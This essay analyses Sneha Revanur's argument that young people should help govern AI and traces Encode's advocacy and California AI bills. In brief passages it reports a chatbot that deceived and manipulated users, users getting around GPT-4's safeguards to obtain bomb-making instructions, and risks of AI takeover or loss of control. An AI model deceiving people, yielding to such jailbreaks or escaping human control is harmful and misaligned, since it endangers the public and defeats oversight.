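# Sneha Revanur's argument that young people have the most at stake in AI and should help govern it

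## Who is Sneha Revanur, and what has she said about her generation and AI?

Sneha Revanur (born 2004) is an American advocate for regulating AI and the founder and president of Encode, an organisation that campaigns for AI laws in the US states and in Congress. She started it as Encode Justice in July 2020, when she was 15 and in high school in San Jose, California, and she later studied Symbolic Systems at Stanford, according to Encode. For its first years, the group was a network of high school and college students.

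Revanur has argued in interviews, op-eds and campaign documents that her generation should help govern AI, for two main reasons. The first, the inheritance claim, is that today's young people will live with the long-run results, good or bad, of the AI that companies build now. The second, the exposure claim, is that young people already experience AI's effects first and most often, for instance through chatbots and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). She has repeated the inheritance claim most, and her wording of it has changed over the years as her view of what AI might do has changed.

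### From a ballot campaign to a policy organisation

Encode Justice began as a campaign against Proposition 25, a November 2020 ballot measure in California that would have abolished cash bail, the money a defendant pays to stay out of jail before trial. Courts would instead have had to use risk assessment tools, algorithms that estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Each of the state's 58 counties could have picked its own algorithm. IVN's *Replacing Cash Bail* explained before the vote that the algorithm would make a recommendation and a judge would make the decision.

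Revanur had read an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into a similar tool already in use in American courts. It found that the tool was twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for black defendants as for white defendants. Until then, she told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2024, she had thought of algorithms as objective and neutral. In the same interview, Drollette's *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”*, she said that 20 or 30 students, many of them from her own school or neighbouring ones, campaigned by contacting voters, running phone banks and writing explanatory material. The measure was rejected by 56% of voters, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). Revanur has said that the students defeated it. Politico's *Meet the Greta Thunberg of AI*, from May 2023,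 describes her as volunteering for a successful campaign, which is probably the safer description for a group of that size in a statewide vote.

The group kept going after the vote and grew quickly once ChatGPT had made AI a public topic. Politico reported 600 student members in 30 countries in May 2023, TIME reported 800 by September, and the group itself counted a thousand in May 2024, all under 25. Revanur told Drollette that the group grew because interest in AI had exploded and Encode Justice had entered the field at the right moment. She has since moved the organisation away from student volunteers and towards professional lobbying and coalitions with other groups.

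Encode is now known mostly for co-sponsoring two California bills, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. Co-sponsoring there means that an outside organisation formally backs a bill and can help negotiate its text. SB 1047 would have regulated the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose a framework (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is narrower. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious risks to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe was more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Chabria's *Tech bros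 hate this college student*, a Los Angeles Times column from the week of the final votes.

### The inheritance claim in her own words

In the May 2023 Politico article, Revanur complained that policymakers were "out of touch". She had just organised a letter from ten youth groups asking for more young people on AI advisory boards. The reporter, not Revanur, remarked that young people must live with the long-term consequences of new technologies.

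Four months later, she made the argument herself in TIME's September 2023 profile of her. "It's our generation that's going to inherit the impacts" of what developers are rushing to build, she said. As a precedent, she cited social media, which she said lawmakers had taken decades to consider regulating seriously, even after the harm to young people was well documented. She also called young people "the next generation of users, consumers, advocates, and developers", which combines the inheritance claim with the exposure claim.

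That autumn, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit, her group, Encode Justice, wrote to congressional leaders with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* describes Encode Justice as a student movement that "represents a generation that will inherit the AI reality we are currently building". She had told TIME something similar, but here the point is made on behalf of a generation and in support of a specific policy, a federal licensing system for AI.

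The narrowest version of Revanur's argument appears in the January 2024 Bulletin interview. Explaining why she had wanted young people involved in the fight over Proposition 25, she said such a system is the one "we're going to inherit entering adulthood". She was referring to a court procedure that her generation would come under within a few years, on turning 18. Because she was looking back, the remark is good evidence of how she explained her motives at 19, but weaker evidence of what she was telling voters at 15.

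Revanur's claim was at its most ambitious in the spring of 2024. In April, after testifying to the California State Senate for an AI bill, she posted that it would help secure "a safer future for my generation" (quoted in American Kahani's *AI With a Cause*). On 16 May her group launched *AI 2030*, a platform of 22 recommendations to world leaders. In it, Revanur, Sunny Gandhi and three colleagues (2024) wrote that young people have "the most to gain — and the most to lose" from AI, and ended with "we have the greatest stake in what happens next". Four days later Fortune (2024) published an op-ed making the same case by Gandhi, then the group's vice president of political affairs. Because Revanur did not write it, it is stronger evidence of the organisation's message than of her own wording. Gandhi wrote that decisions about AI would "disproportionately affect us" and the children his generation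 would have.

Revanur's op-ed *We Must Put an End to AI’s Culture of Secrecy* (Revanur, 2024) appeared in TIME on 5 June 2024, after current and former employees of AI companies published a letter about secrecy in the industry. She described a few powerful men in Silicon Valley writing everyone's future without asking. "As a young person who will inherit that future, I’m deeply alarmed," she wrote. A paragraph later she extended her concern beyond young people, saying the companies were gambling with the safety of her generation "and every generation before and after it". She ended by asking for a place in the conversation for "each of us", and described young people as a group that others must bring to the table.

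In September 2025, with SB 53 about to go to its final votes, she put it to Chabria like this: "Whatever long-term future AI creates, whether that's positive or negative", her generation will be the one to experience it. (A syndicated copy of the column carries a date in May 2023, which cannot be right, since the column discusses those votes.)

Revanur's core claim, that decisions made now will have lasting effects and people who are young now will live with them, barely changed in two years. The word "inherit" appears in nearly every version. The 2025 wording, that the future may be good or bad, has a precedent in the phrase "most to gain" in AI 2030. Revanur also told Drollette that AI could still be "a force for good", and she has not argued that her generation will inherit a disaster whatever happens.

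Revanur's claims about her generation vary in strength. Hardly anyone would dispute that young people will live with the results of AI, which is a claim about time. The claim that they have the greatest stake needs more support because it compares them with everyone else. That claim appears explicitly in AI 2030, a manifesto with five authors. When Revanur speaks for herself, she usually says something softer, although "it's our generation" does single out one age group. In her TIME op-ed, where she had the most control over the words, she extended the danger to people of every age.

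### From unreliable algorithms to very capable ones

Revanur kept making much the same claim but almost completely changed the harm she cited for it. She gave her fullest account of this in an interview with Qureshi (2026), recorded on 26 and 28 May 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems.

Revanur said that in 2020 she expected society to hand more and more authority to AI, and criminal justice was her main example. She thought the danger was that AI "wouldn’t be good enough" and that people would overrate it, deferring to biased or otherwise unreliable systems for the sake of efficiency. Proposition 25 fits this worry well because judges would have kept the final decision under the measure, so a bad risk score would have done harm mainly when judges trusted it.

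Revanur once worried that people would rely on AI systems that were weaker than they believed. By 2026 she feared that people were underestimating AI instead, telling Qureshi that society "is greatly underestimating and underpreparing for AI capabilities". Some of her views have stayed the same. She says she already believed in 2020 that politicians were paying far too little attention to AI and that it would one day be a top issue for voters.

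Revanur says she used to doubt how capable AI would become, and friends who knew about her advocacy tried and failed to change her mind. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year of college. She said that using language models every day left her "humbled" by how dismissive she had been, and she decided that she would have to tolerate much more extrapolation and imagination to avoid being surprised again by the next advance.

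Reports from the time are useful because people often simplify their own changes of mind in retrospect. In September 2021 the group was lobbying legislators and running online seminars about the harms of facial recognition, according to Metz in *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*. This work fits the early worry about faulty and intrusive tools. In May 2023 Revanur told Politico that her group had been "somewhat skeptical about the risks of generative AI", meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. She said of the letter from the ten youth groups, "We see this open letter as a marking point that we’re pivoting."

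The two accounts differ slightly on the cause. Politico traced her "aha moment" to a February 2023 New York Times article about a seductive and conniving chatbot, and described a growing concern that such systems could deceive and manipulate people. In 2026 she talked about how capable ChatGPT was. Both accounts place the turn in the same few months, so they hardly conflict, but her later emphasis on capability rather than bad behavior may partly reflect what she has come to believe since.

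Revanur's focus shifted gradually towards catastrophic risks, and at first she added new fears without dropping the old ones. In their autumn 2023 statement, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute listed algorithmic bias, disinformation and job losses alongside the possibility that humans might lose control of AI that surpasses them at most tasks. They called it a "false choice" to address only one set of dangers. Revanur likewise told Drollette that her organisation was shifting towards catastrophic threats without losing sight of existing harms. She gave two examples of the newer threats: users had got around GPT-4's safeguards to obtain bomb-making instructions, and an AI system meant for drug discovery had designed tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. By September 2024, she was using catastrophe as shorthand for the whole problem, saying in *UNBURDENED*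 (The Ink, 2024), "I don't want us to have to wait for an A.I. Chernobyl."

In the 2026 interview, Revanur mentions biased algorithms mainly as her starting point. Her concerns now include AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the power that very advanced AI could give to a single president. She still looks for political candidates who also have plans for job losses and children's safety, but says few have both these plans and an interest in catastrophic risk.

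A later vote can repeal a bad bail law, and a court can stop using a biased tool. But Revanur told Drollette that if humans lost meaningful control of AI, the damage "could be unrecoverable", in which case no later generation could correct the mistake. The point about inheriting AI therefore matters much more for loss of control than for bad laws or biased tools.

In at least one interview, with 80,000 Hours, Revanur makes her case without arguing from her generation's stake in AI. She talks instead about lobbying, coalitions and the 2028 presidential election, which she thinks could be the most important in history because the winner may be in office when AI becomes superhuman. This may just reflect the audience, since people who listen to a programme about AI risk are probably interested already, whatever their age. Only three months earlier, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's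 *The Future According to Gen Z* (2026) had introduced her, at 22, as someone trying to win young people a say in the future of AI.

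## Why would the young have more at stake, and does the reasoning hold?

Revanur has made her case for young people in pieces, over several years of interviews. Put in order, the pieces make roughly this argument:

1. Today's young people will live with the long-run results of AI (the inheritance claim). Revanur says this often.
2. Young people already meet AI's effects first and most often (the exposure claim). She says this too.
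3. Lawmakers act too late when left to themselves, as they did with social media. She says this.
4. Officials lack the technical knowledge to govern AI well. She says parts of this. She called policymakers "out of touch" in 2023, and in 2026 she said that state governments are often short of expertise.
5. People with a large stake in a decision should have a say in it. She leaves this unsaid, but the conclusion does not follow without it.
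6. Elections, and older people who care about the young, do not already give the young enough of a say. She leaves this mostly unsaid.
7. So young people should have a say in governing AI. She says this: "we deserve a seat at the table," she told TIME in 2023.

### How much longer will the young live with the results?

The inheritance claim is partly about how many years people have left to live, so official life tables are a fair way to test it. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026) calculate in *United States Life Tables, 2024* that the average American has 59.7 years left at age 20 and 23.6 at age 60. How much this difference matters depends on the kind of harm.

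If AI makes every future year somewhat worse, for example through permanent surveillance, a 20-year-old has about two and a half times as many bad years ahead as a 60-year-old. If the harm lasts only ten years, as a weak job market might, both groups experience nearly all of it, because about 99% of 20-year-olds and 88% of 60-year-olds live through the next ten years. A third possibility is that a catastrophe kills everyone three years from now. For this case, the table uses the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* because it lists every year of age, though only for men and women separately.

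| Harm | Person now aged 20 | Person now aged 60 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurs every year for life | 59.7 years of harm | 23.6 years of harm | 2.5 |
| Lasts for the next ten years | 10.0 years of harm | 9.5 years of harm | 1.05 |
| Kills everyone in three years | 53.9 (men) or 58.8 (women) years of life lost | 19.6 (men) or 22.3 (women) years of life lost | 2.8 (men) or 2.6 (women) |

(The ten-year row assumes that deaths fall evenly between the ages that Arias and colleagues list.)

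The catastrophe would kill everyone alive at the time, but the young would lose far more years. Whether this gives them a greater stake depends on what makes death bad. If it is the number of years lost, the young have much more to lose. But young and old would both lose all the life they have left, and someone who thinks everyone has an equal claim not to be killed will see no difference between them. In her TIME op-ed, Revanur leans towards the view that everyone's stake is equal, since she describes the danger as extending to every generation.

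These tables assume that death rates stay at the level of a single year. If medicine keeps improving, a 20-year-old will have more decades to benefit than an older person, so the real gap in years is probably somewhat wider.

The inheritance claim therefore works best for lasting harms that people survive, such as a loss of control that left humanity alive but powerless. It works badly for short shocks, and it is an awkward fit for extinction, which would leave no one to inherit the harm. This is a mild problem for Revanur, who now worries mainly about catastrophe.

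### The young would have longer to enjoy the benefits too

The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If AI made every future year a little better, the 20-year-old would get two and a half times as much of the improvement. A longer stake is a reason to want a say, but it doesn't settle whether to use that say to speed AI up or slow it down. *AI 2030* acknowledges this in its line about having the most to gain and the most to lose.

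An argument for caution needs something more, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) may supply in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when people alive today, considering only their own interests, should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. A launch might kill everyone, but it might also lead to cures for ageing, and people go on dying of ordinary causes while it is delayed.

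In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years if it goes well, because everyone would then have the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Bostrom uses an average person here, but the life-table figures fit into the same formula. The highest acceptable risk is about 96% for a 20-year-old and 98% for a 60-year-old, so age matters very little if the gain is as large as Bostrom thinks it could be. Age would matter much more if the gain were modest. If success added only 20 years of life, the limits would be about 25% for the 20-year-old and 46% for the 60-year-old.

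That model only compares launching now with never launching, and age matters more once waiting is possible. Bostrom points out that the young can tolerate a longer delay while researchers make AI safer, whereas many old people would die before the launch. At 2024 death rates, about one in 100 people now aged 20 would die during a ten-year wait, compared with about one in eight people now aged 60. This gives the young a self-interested reason for caution that the old mostly lack. That reason seems to me better than the inheritance claim because it depends on what each group loses by waiting.

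People's preferences do not always match such a calculation. By Bostrom's reckoning, Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, has more reason to favor speed than a student does. Yet he finds the case for speed abhorrent, and writes about his own chances of reaching 65 before AI kills him. He is only one person, but his reply shows how much a person's view of speed depends on the risk they expect, whatever their age.

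### What if advanced AI arrives soon?

If AI's decisive changes are 30 years away, about 95% of today's 20-year-olds will live to see them, compared with 29% of today's 60-year-olds. If they are three years away, at least 96% of both groups will. Short timelines therefore weaken the idea that AI's effects are mainly a problem for the young.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group, the AI Futures Project, had given even odds that an AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029. The group changed its mind mainly because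 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

Some other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also devotes a section to the many sceptics.

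Even if AI arrives soon, its effects could last for decades. If decisions in the next few years settle who controls AI for half a century, today's 20-year-olds will live with the result for much longer than today's 60-year-olds. But if AI cures ageing, as Bostrom imagines, the gap in remaining years will close, because a 60-year-old who lives to see the cure will have the same 1,400 years ahead as everyone else.

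Short timelines better support a different argument, that young people cannot wait for political power to come with age, as they are usually told it will. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the winner of the 2028 election may be in office when AI becomes superhuman. Every American who is now 15 or younger will be too young to vote in that election, and Revanur will still be under 25, the minimum age for the House of Representatives.

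If Lifland and colleagues are right, even the 2028 presidential election may be too late. The winner takes office in January 2029, and voters have already chosen the president and Congress who will be in charge in 2027. To have a say, a teenager would then need to act almost at once by some means other than voting, such as testifying or helping to draft a bill.

### Do young people meet AI's effects first?

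In *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*, Quach (2024) asked Revanur and Adam Billen, her group's director of policy, what worried young people most. Billen named deepfakes and disinformation first, and said people his age wondered whether their studies would still be relevant in 10 or 15 years. Revanur talked about young people who turn to chatbots when they should turn to friends, family or mental health professionals.

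Some of her other examples have less to do with age. She told Drollette about algorithms that screen job applications, assess defendants and recognise faces on surveillance cameras. These systems also affect 50-year-olds who apply for jobs or stand trial.

Jobs offer a better test because researchers can compare age groups directly. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

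The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, and much less because they let workers go. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mainly helps workers with their tasks.

This is close to what the exposure claim predicts, but the authors describe their findings as early indicators, not as proof that AI caused the gap. The pattern persists when they leave out technology firms but shrinks when they control for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the divergence is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. According to a policy brief from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the US and the UK since 2022.

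Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no evidence that AI had raised unemployment among recent graduates. They used the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

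The two results can both be true. If a graduate fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment doesn't rise. The studies also cover different groups, since many recent graduates never look for work in the most exposed occupations. Together, they suggest that AI may be closing some of the usual ways into a career, but they give little support to the idea that it has already put a generation out of work.

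### Slow lawmakers and missing expertise

Revanur cites social media as a precedent for acting late. She slightly exaggerated in 2023 when she described "decades" of delay, since Facebook launched in 2004, but the delay was real.

AI regulation has not followed her precedent everywhere. California enacted SB 53 less than three years after ChatGPT's release, and Revanur told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that the Illinois legislature had just passed a bill requiring outside audits of AI companies. Her precedent fits Congress better. In the same interview, she described a third round of fighting against federal attempts to block state AI laws.

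It is also unclear whether involving more young people in policymaking would have made lawmakers act sooner on social media. Mark Zuckerberg was 19 when he launched Facebook. Revanur's own explanations mostly concern money and power. She told Quach that companies could make small design changes that would barely affect their profits but dramatically affect users, and she told 80,000 Hours that an "army of lobbyists" can defeat a good case. Young people on an advisory board would not remove that pressure, although they might make it harder for officials to ignore the harm.

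The claim about expertise has a similar weakness. If officials know too little about AI, the obvious remedy is to hire people who know more. Revanur's current proposals are close to this, and they don't depend on anyone's age. She wants expert staff in the state offices that enforce the new laws. She also wants Congress and the courts to use AI more, because she fears that the executive branch will understand its power first and leave them uninformed.

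Young people can more plausibly offer experience as users. In 2023 Revanur's college friends were using ChatGPT for everything from emails to professors to breakup texts, according to TIME. She told Drollette that older generations are "more removed from the frontline impacts of technology" and therefore less sceptical of it. Experience as a user is useful for writing rules about chatbots and deepfakes, but much less useful for judging whether a company's safety protocol would stop its model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

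### Does a stake earn a say?

Young people may have a great deal at stake in AI, but a further principle is needed to show that this gives them a right to help govern it. Political theorists have proposed at least two. The works below long predate Encode and do not discuss Revanur.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin examines the idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should take part in making it. He argues that a consistent version would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means nearly everyone in the world. Young people would qualify, but so would 60-year-olds and people in countries with no AI companies.

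To justify a "seat at the table", Revanur would need to show only that her generation is affected by AI and lacks a voice, not that it has more at stake than others. This argument is strongest for people under 18, who cannot vote, and weaker for college students, most of whom can.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that people should have power in proportion to their stakes in a decision. This could justify giving the young a larger say than the old. But years of life left would be a poor measure of those stakes, because hardly anyone would accept that groups who die younger should have less say over AI. At age 20, American women have 62.1 years left on average and men have 57.4, according to Arias and colleagues. Asian Americans have 66.3 years left at that age, while American Indians and Alaska Natives have 52.5.

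Bostrom discusses an opposing view, that people with few years left are worse off and their interests deserve extra weight. He rejects the view that a life is more or less complete at about 70, which would favour the young. He argues that people want to stop at 70 largely because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which advanced AI might remove.

Another difficulty is that small children have a longer stake than student activists. A newborn American can expect to live 79.0 years, a five-year-old another 74.5, and a 20-year-old another 59.7. People not yet born will live with the effects of AI later still. If a longer stake earns a larger say, small children have a stronger claim than Revanur, though they cannot exercise it themselves.

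Someone has to speak for young children, and it could be a parent or grandparent instead of a student. Parents and grandparents often care more about a particular child's future than about their own. Bostrom thinks this is roughly balanced by young people's concern for their parents and grandparents, who have less time to wait. But he is writing about when to launch superintelligence, not about who should represent children. A 40-year-old parent has at least as good a claim to represent a five-year-old as a college student does.

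## What say has she asked for, and can her group speak for young people?

Since 2023, Revanur has asked for seats on government boards, meetings with officials, and a part in drafting laws. Encode made the most progress in drafting laws, where its members' age probably mattered least.

### A letter, a meeting and the boards

On 1 May 2023, Encode Justice and nine other youth organisations sent the Youth Open Letter on AI Risks to congressional leaders and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They asked for more young people on the boards that oversee AI or advise the government about it, and for policymakers to "improve technical literacy in government". Revanur told Politico that the congressional staffers she met almost always worked on judiciary or commerce matters and lacked expertise in technology, and that state legislatures tended to be worse.

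She was blunter in her college newspaper, The Williams Record. *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice in AI regulation* quotes her describing Congress as full of people who are "very old, very out of touch with technology". She also told Politico that her group expected to take more direct action and that the risks of AI could justify "more confrontational" methods, though the group eventually turned to lobbying.

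In July 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris invited Revanur and nine leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups to discuss AI. The guests described scams aimed at older people, a biased algorithm that denied women job interviews, and automated trackers that pushed warehouse workers to skip breaks, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris’s Meeting with Consumer Protection, Labor, and Civil Rights Leaders on AI* (2023). None of these examples was specifically about young people. The heads of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, also attended, so Revanur was speaking for one affected group among several. Everyone agreed that more work on safeguards was urgent, but the White House reported no new policy or appointment.

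There appears to be no public record of a federal board adding a young member because of the letter. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up a board of 22 people to advise it on AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) gives the full list, which includes the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, NVIDIA and Delta Air Lines, a governor and a mayor, but nobody from a youth group. Two of the other guests at the Harris meeting, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, got seats.

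Later that year the U.S. Department of Commerce added four people to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. All four had held senior posts in government, business or universities. The committee's first 27 members had joined in 2022, before the letter.

Some governments have since created separate bodies for young people. In August 2026 California held the first meeting of its Teen Tech Council, with 20 teenagers from more than ten school districts. Governor Newsom said that "our young people have the most at stake" and that today's technology and policies "will shape the world they inherit tomorrow" (Governor of California, *First Partner Siebel Newsom, Governor Newsom, and #HalfTheStory launch California’s first Teen Tech Council*, 2026). At a TIME dinner in 2023, Revanur had spoken of technology that "will shape the world my generation inherits tomorrow". The similar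 wording doesn't prove that he got the idea from her. His office credited #HalfTheStory, a nonprofit that works on young people's relationship with technology, and did not mention Encode or the letter.

The ten groups had asked for places on existing AI advisory boards, and a teen council is a weaker version of that. California plans to recruit council members from across the state, train them in civics and digital wellness in spring 2027, and have them lead projects in their communities. The state says the members will "weigh in" on its decisions, but it has not named any decision in which it must consider their advice.

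England's version has a narrower subject, AI in schools. In *A new youth advisory board to share experiences and views on AI in education*, the Children's Commissioner invited up to 16 people aged 16 to 18 to advise the government. Neither body has a specific role in regulating frontier AI, which is now Revanur's main worry.

### What AI 2030 asked for

A year after the letter, Encode Justice published AI 2030, with its claim that young people have the greatest stake in AI. A demand for seats would have followed naturally, but none of the 22 recommendations asks for one. Revanur and colleagues mostly ask governments and companies to protect people:

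| Theme | Recommendations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and human connection | 9 | Label AI-generated content; tell users when they are talking to a machine; let users opt out of AI features |
| Rights and freedoms | 4 | Public impact assessments and independent audits; a way to seek redress |
| Economic future | 3 | A global retraining fund; willingness to consider a universal basic income |
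| Autonomous weapons | 2 | A treaty banning offensive weapons that lack meaningful human control |
| International cooperation | 4 | A global authority that sets safety standards; a research institute modelled on CERN; national rules that require evaluations and make negligent developers liable |

Revanur wanted young people heard at the international AI summit in Seoul the following week. "We want young people and their concerns to be on the agenda," she said in a Washington Post article that Encode republished. But she described the underlying claim as a duty owed by world leaders, who she said "have a particular duty to us" because her generation will inherit the effects of AI (South China Morning Post, *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*). Leaders could meet that duty without giving young people a role in making decisions.

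The platform's website divides the prominent signatories into "Today's Leaders" and "Tomorrow's Leaders". The first group includes the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The second includes the five authors, all aged 22 or under. Audrey Tang, who had been Taiwan's digital minister until that week, told the South China Morning Post that the appeal lay in the group's "comprehensive approach to ethical AI development". But Neil Zhu Xiaohu, who founded a Chinese centre for AI safety, said that young people should be heard.

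These signatures are good evidence that serious people found the proposals sensible. They tell us little about what young people wanted.

Revanur told Quach that the platform was also a to-do list for her own group, Encode, and parts of it have become law. The platform called on companies to limit deepfake pornography. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Encode lobbied for, makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires online platforms to remove them. The platform also called for national rules on frontier AI, but Encode has so far won state laws instead. The demand for liability has made less progress. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that even having the word "liability" in the room seems to be "politically toxic".

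### In the room for SB 1047 and SB 53

Revanur says that co-sponsoring SB 1047 and SB 53 gave Encode an inside role in many of the negotiations, which advocacy groups rarely get in other states. Senator Wiener, who wrote the bills, still made many of the decisions.

Her best example of Encode's influence concerns internal deployment, a company's own use of an AI model it has not released to the public. Industry lobbyists wanted to remove internal deployment from SB 53, and Revanur says it stayed primarily because Encode negotiated hard for it. Employees who see a danger in such a model can now report it to the state through a secure channel. This could matter a great deal because, as she points out, the most capable models are no longer the ones the public can use.

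Encode also had to give up SB 53's requirement for third-party audits, which Revanur thought was very central to the original bill. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which requires such audits, and Encode appeared beside Governor Pritzker when he signed it.

This is mostly Revanur's own account of her group's influence, though she conceded to 80,000 Hours that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory". New reasoning models had already made legislators anxious, and Newsom's expert group had recommended the transparency rules and whistleblower protections that became the core of the bill. But she argues that the fight over SB 1047 led Newsom to convene those experts. That seems plausible, since he convened them after vetoing that bill. Seve Christian, the lead legislative staffer for SB 53, would be well placed to confirm or correct the rest, but has since become Encode's director of California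 policy and so is no longer a neutral witness.

Encode seems to have got into these negotiations through its expertise and alliances rather than its members' age. Revanur credits "high-context" advocates, who know the details of AI safety well enough to defend a clause when a company's lobbyist wants it removed. She also credits the group's work in winning support for SB 1047 from labour unions and Hollywood actors. Encode's *In the News* lists an op-ed she wrote with Jason George, an actor in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, urging Newsom to act.

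Encode won a say for an organisation that young people had founded and still ran. That is an achievement, but other young people gained no regular way to take part in drafting the laws.

### From a thousand members to ten staff

In its early campaigns, the group often claimed to speak for far more people than its members. In a joint letter in autumn 2023, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute described the student group as representing a whole generation. AI 2030 claims that it "represents millions of young people across the globe".

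The membership figures were much smaller:

| Date | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 600 | Politico |
| September 2023 | 800 | TIME |
| Autumn 2023 | Nearly 900 | Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute |
| January 2024 | 900 | Drollette |
| May 2024 | 1,000 | Revanur and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | 1,300 | Encode |

(The numbers are approximate. In spring 2023, Politico put the 600 members in 30 countries and The Williams Record put them in 40.)

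When Encode published AI 2030, it had at most one member for every 2,000 young people it said it represented. An organisation can speak for a much larger public, but it needs some way of knowing what that public thinks. Encode's members had chosen to join a campaign about AI, so they were probably more worried about it than most people their age. They may also have differed from their peers in other ways. The leader of the North Carolina chapter told EFF, a digital rights group, that most of the chapter's students lived around Research Triangle Park, a centre of the technology industry.

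Quach asked Revanur in 2024 how she worked out what such a large group wanted. Revanur said Encode Justice ran workshops in high school and college classrooms, where it asked students how they felt about AI and how they used it. She acknowledged that young people's circumstances vary widely and that in some countries internet access is still the more basic problem.

The workshops were a sensible way to hear from students who would never have joined a campaign, but a poor substitute for a survey. They were part of the group's public awareness work, and students who have just heard from an advocacy group about the risks of AI may give different answers from students who haven't. Design It For Us, another youth coalition, instead worked with the think tank Data for Progress to study the views of American voters of all ages before launching its own AI platform, according to The Up and Up's *First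 look*.

By the end of 2024, Encode had begun to describe itself differently. It called itself "the world's first and largest youth movement" for safe AI in some of that season's press releases, but a leading voice in responsible AI and national security in the announcement of a law on AI and nuclear weapons. By 2026, it described itself on its website as "a small advocacy team" of ten people, including lawyers and former government staff. The website still lists the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund among Encode's donors.

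Revanur gave 80,000 Hours two reasons for the change. The first was practical. The group could get many volunteers to call their member of Congress, but unpaid high school and college students were hard to organise, and their efforts seldom led to the political results she wanted.

Her other reason was honesty. She said it was "almost impossible" for her to claim to be "the voice of the people", because people's views on AI are so diverse and often ill-formed, and she did not want to "play up support that might not actually be there". She added that the claim would not have been true of the old organisation either. She was talking about the public in general, but the same objection applies to young people, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim to represent millions.

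In 2023 Revanur told The Williams Record that the group should continue to be led by "a true young person", and that she would soon pass it on to a younger leader. Three years later she remains its president. She is still young, but nobody on the staff is of high school age.

### Letting other groups speak for themselves

Encode now brings together organisations that already have firm views on particular issues. Revanur lists mothers whose children died after using AI companions, singers and actors who want to stop others from cloning their voices, and conservatives who put family first. Adam Billen, now co-executive director, runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies. The allies have mainly worked together to stop Congress from blocking state AI laws.

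Revanur says this method is more honest because Encode doesn't put words in anyone's mouth. A mother who describes her child's death is speaking about something she knows, and legislators can judge how many other people share her view. But the allies want different things, and Revanur admits that it is easier to unite them against a common enemy than behind a common proposal. A singer may oppose a federal ban on state laws because it would leave her voice unprotected, without endorsing rules on bioweapons or loss of control.

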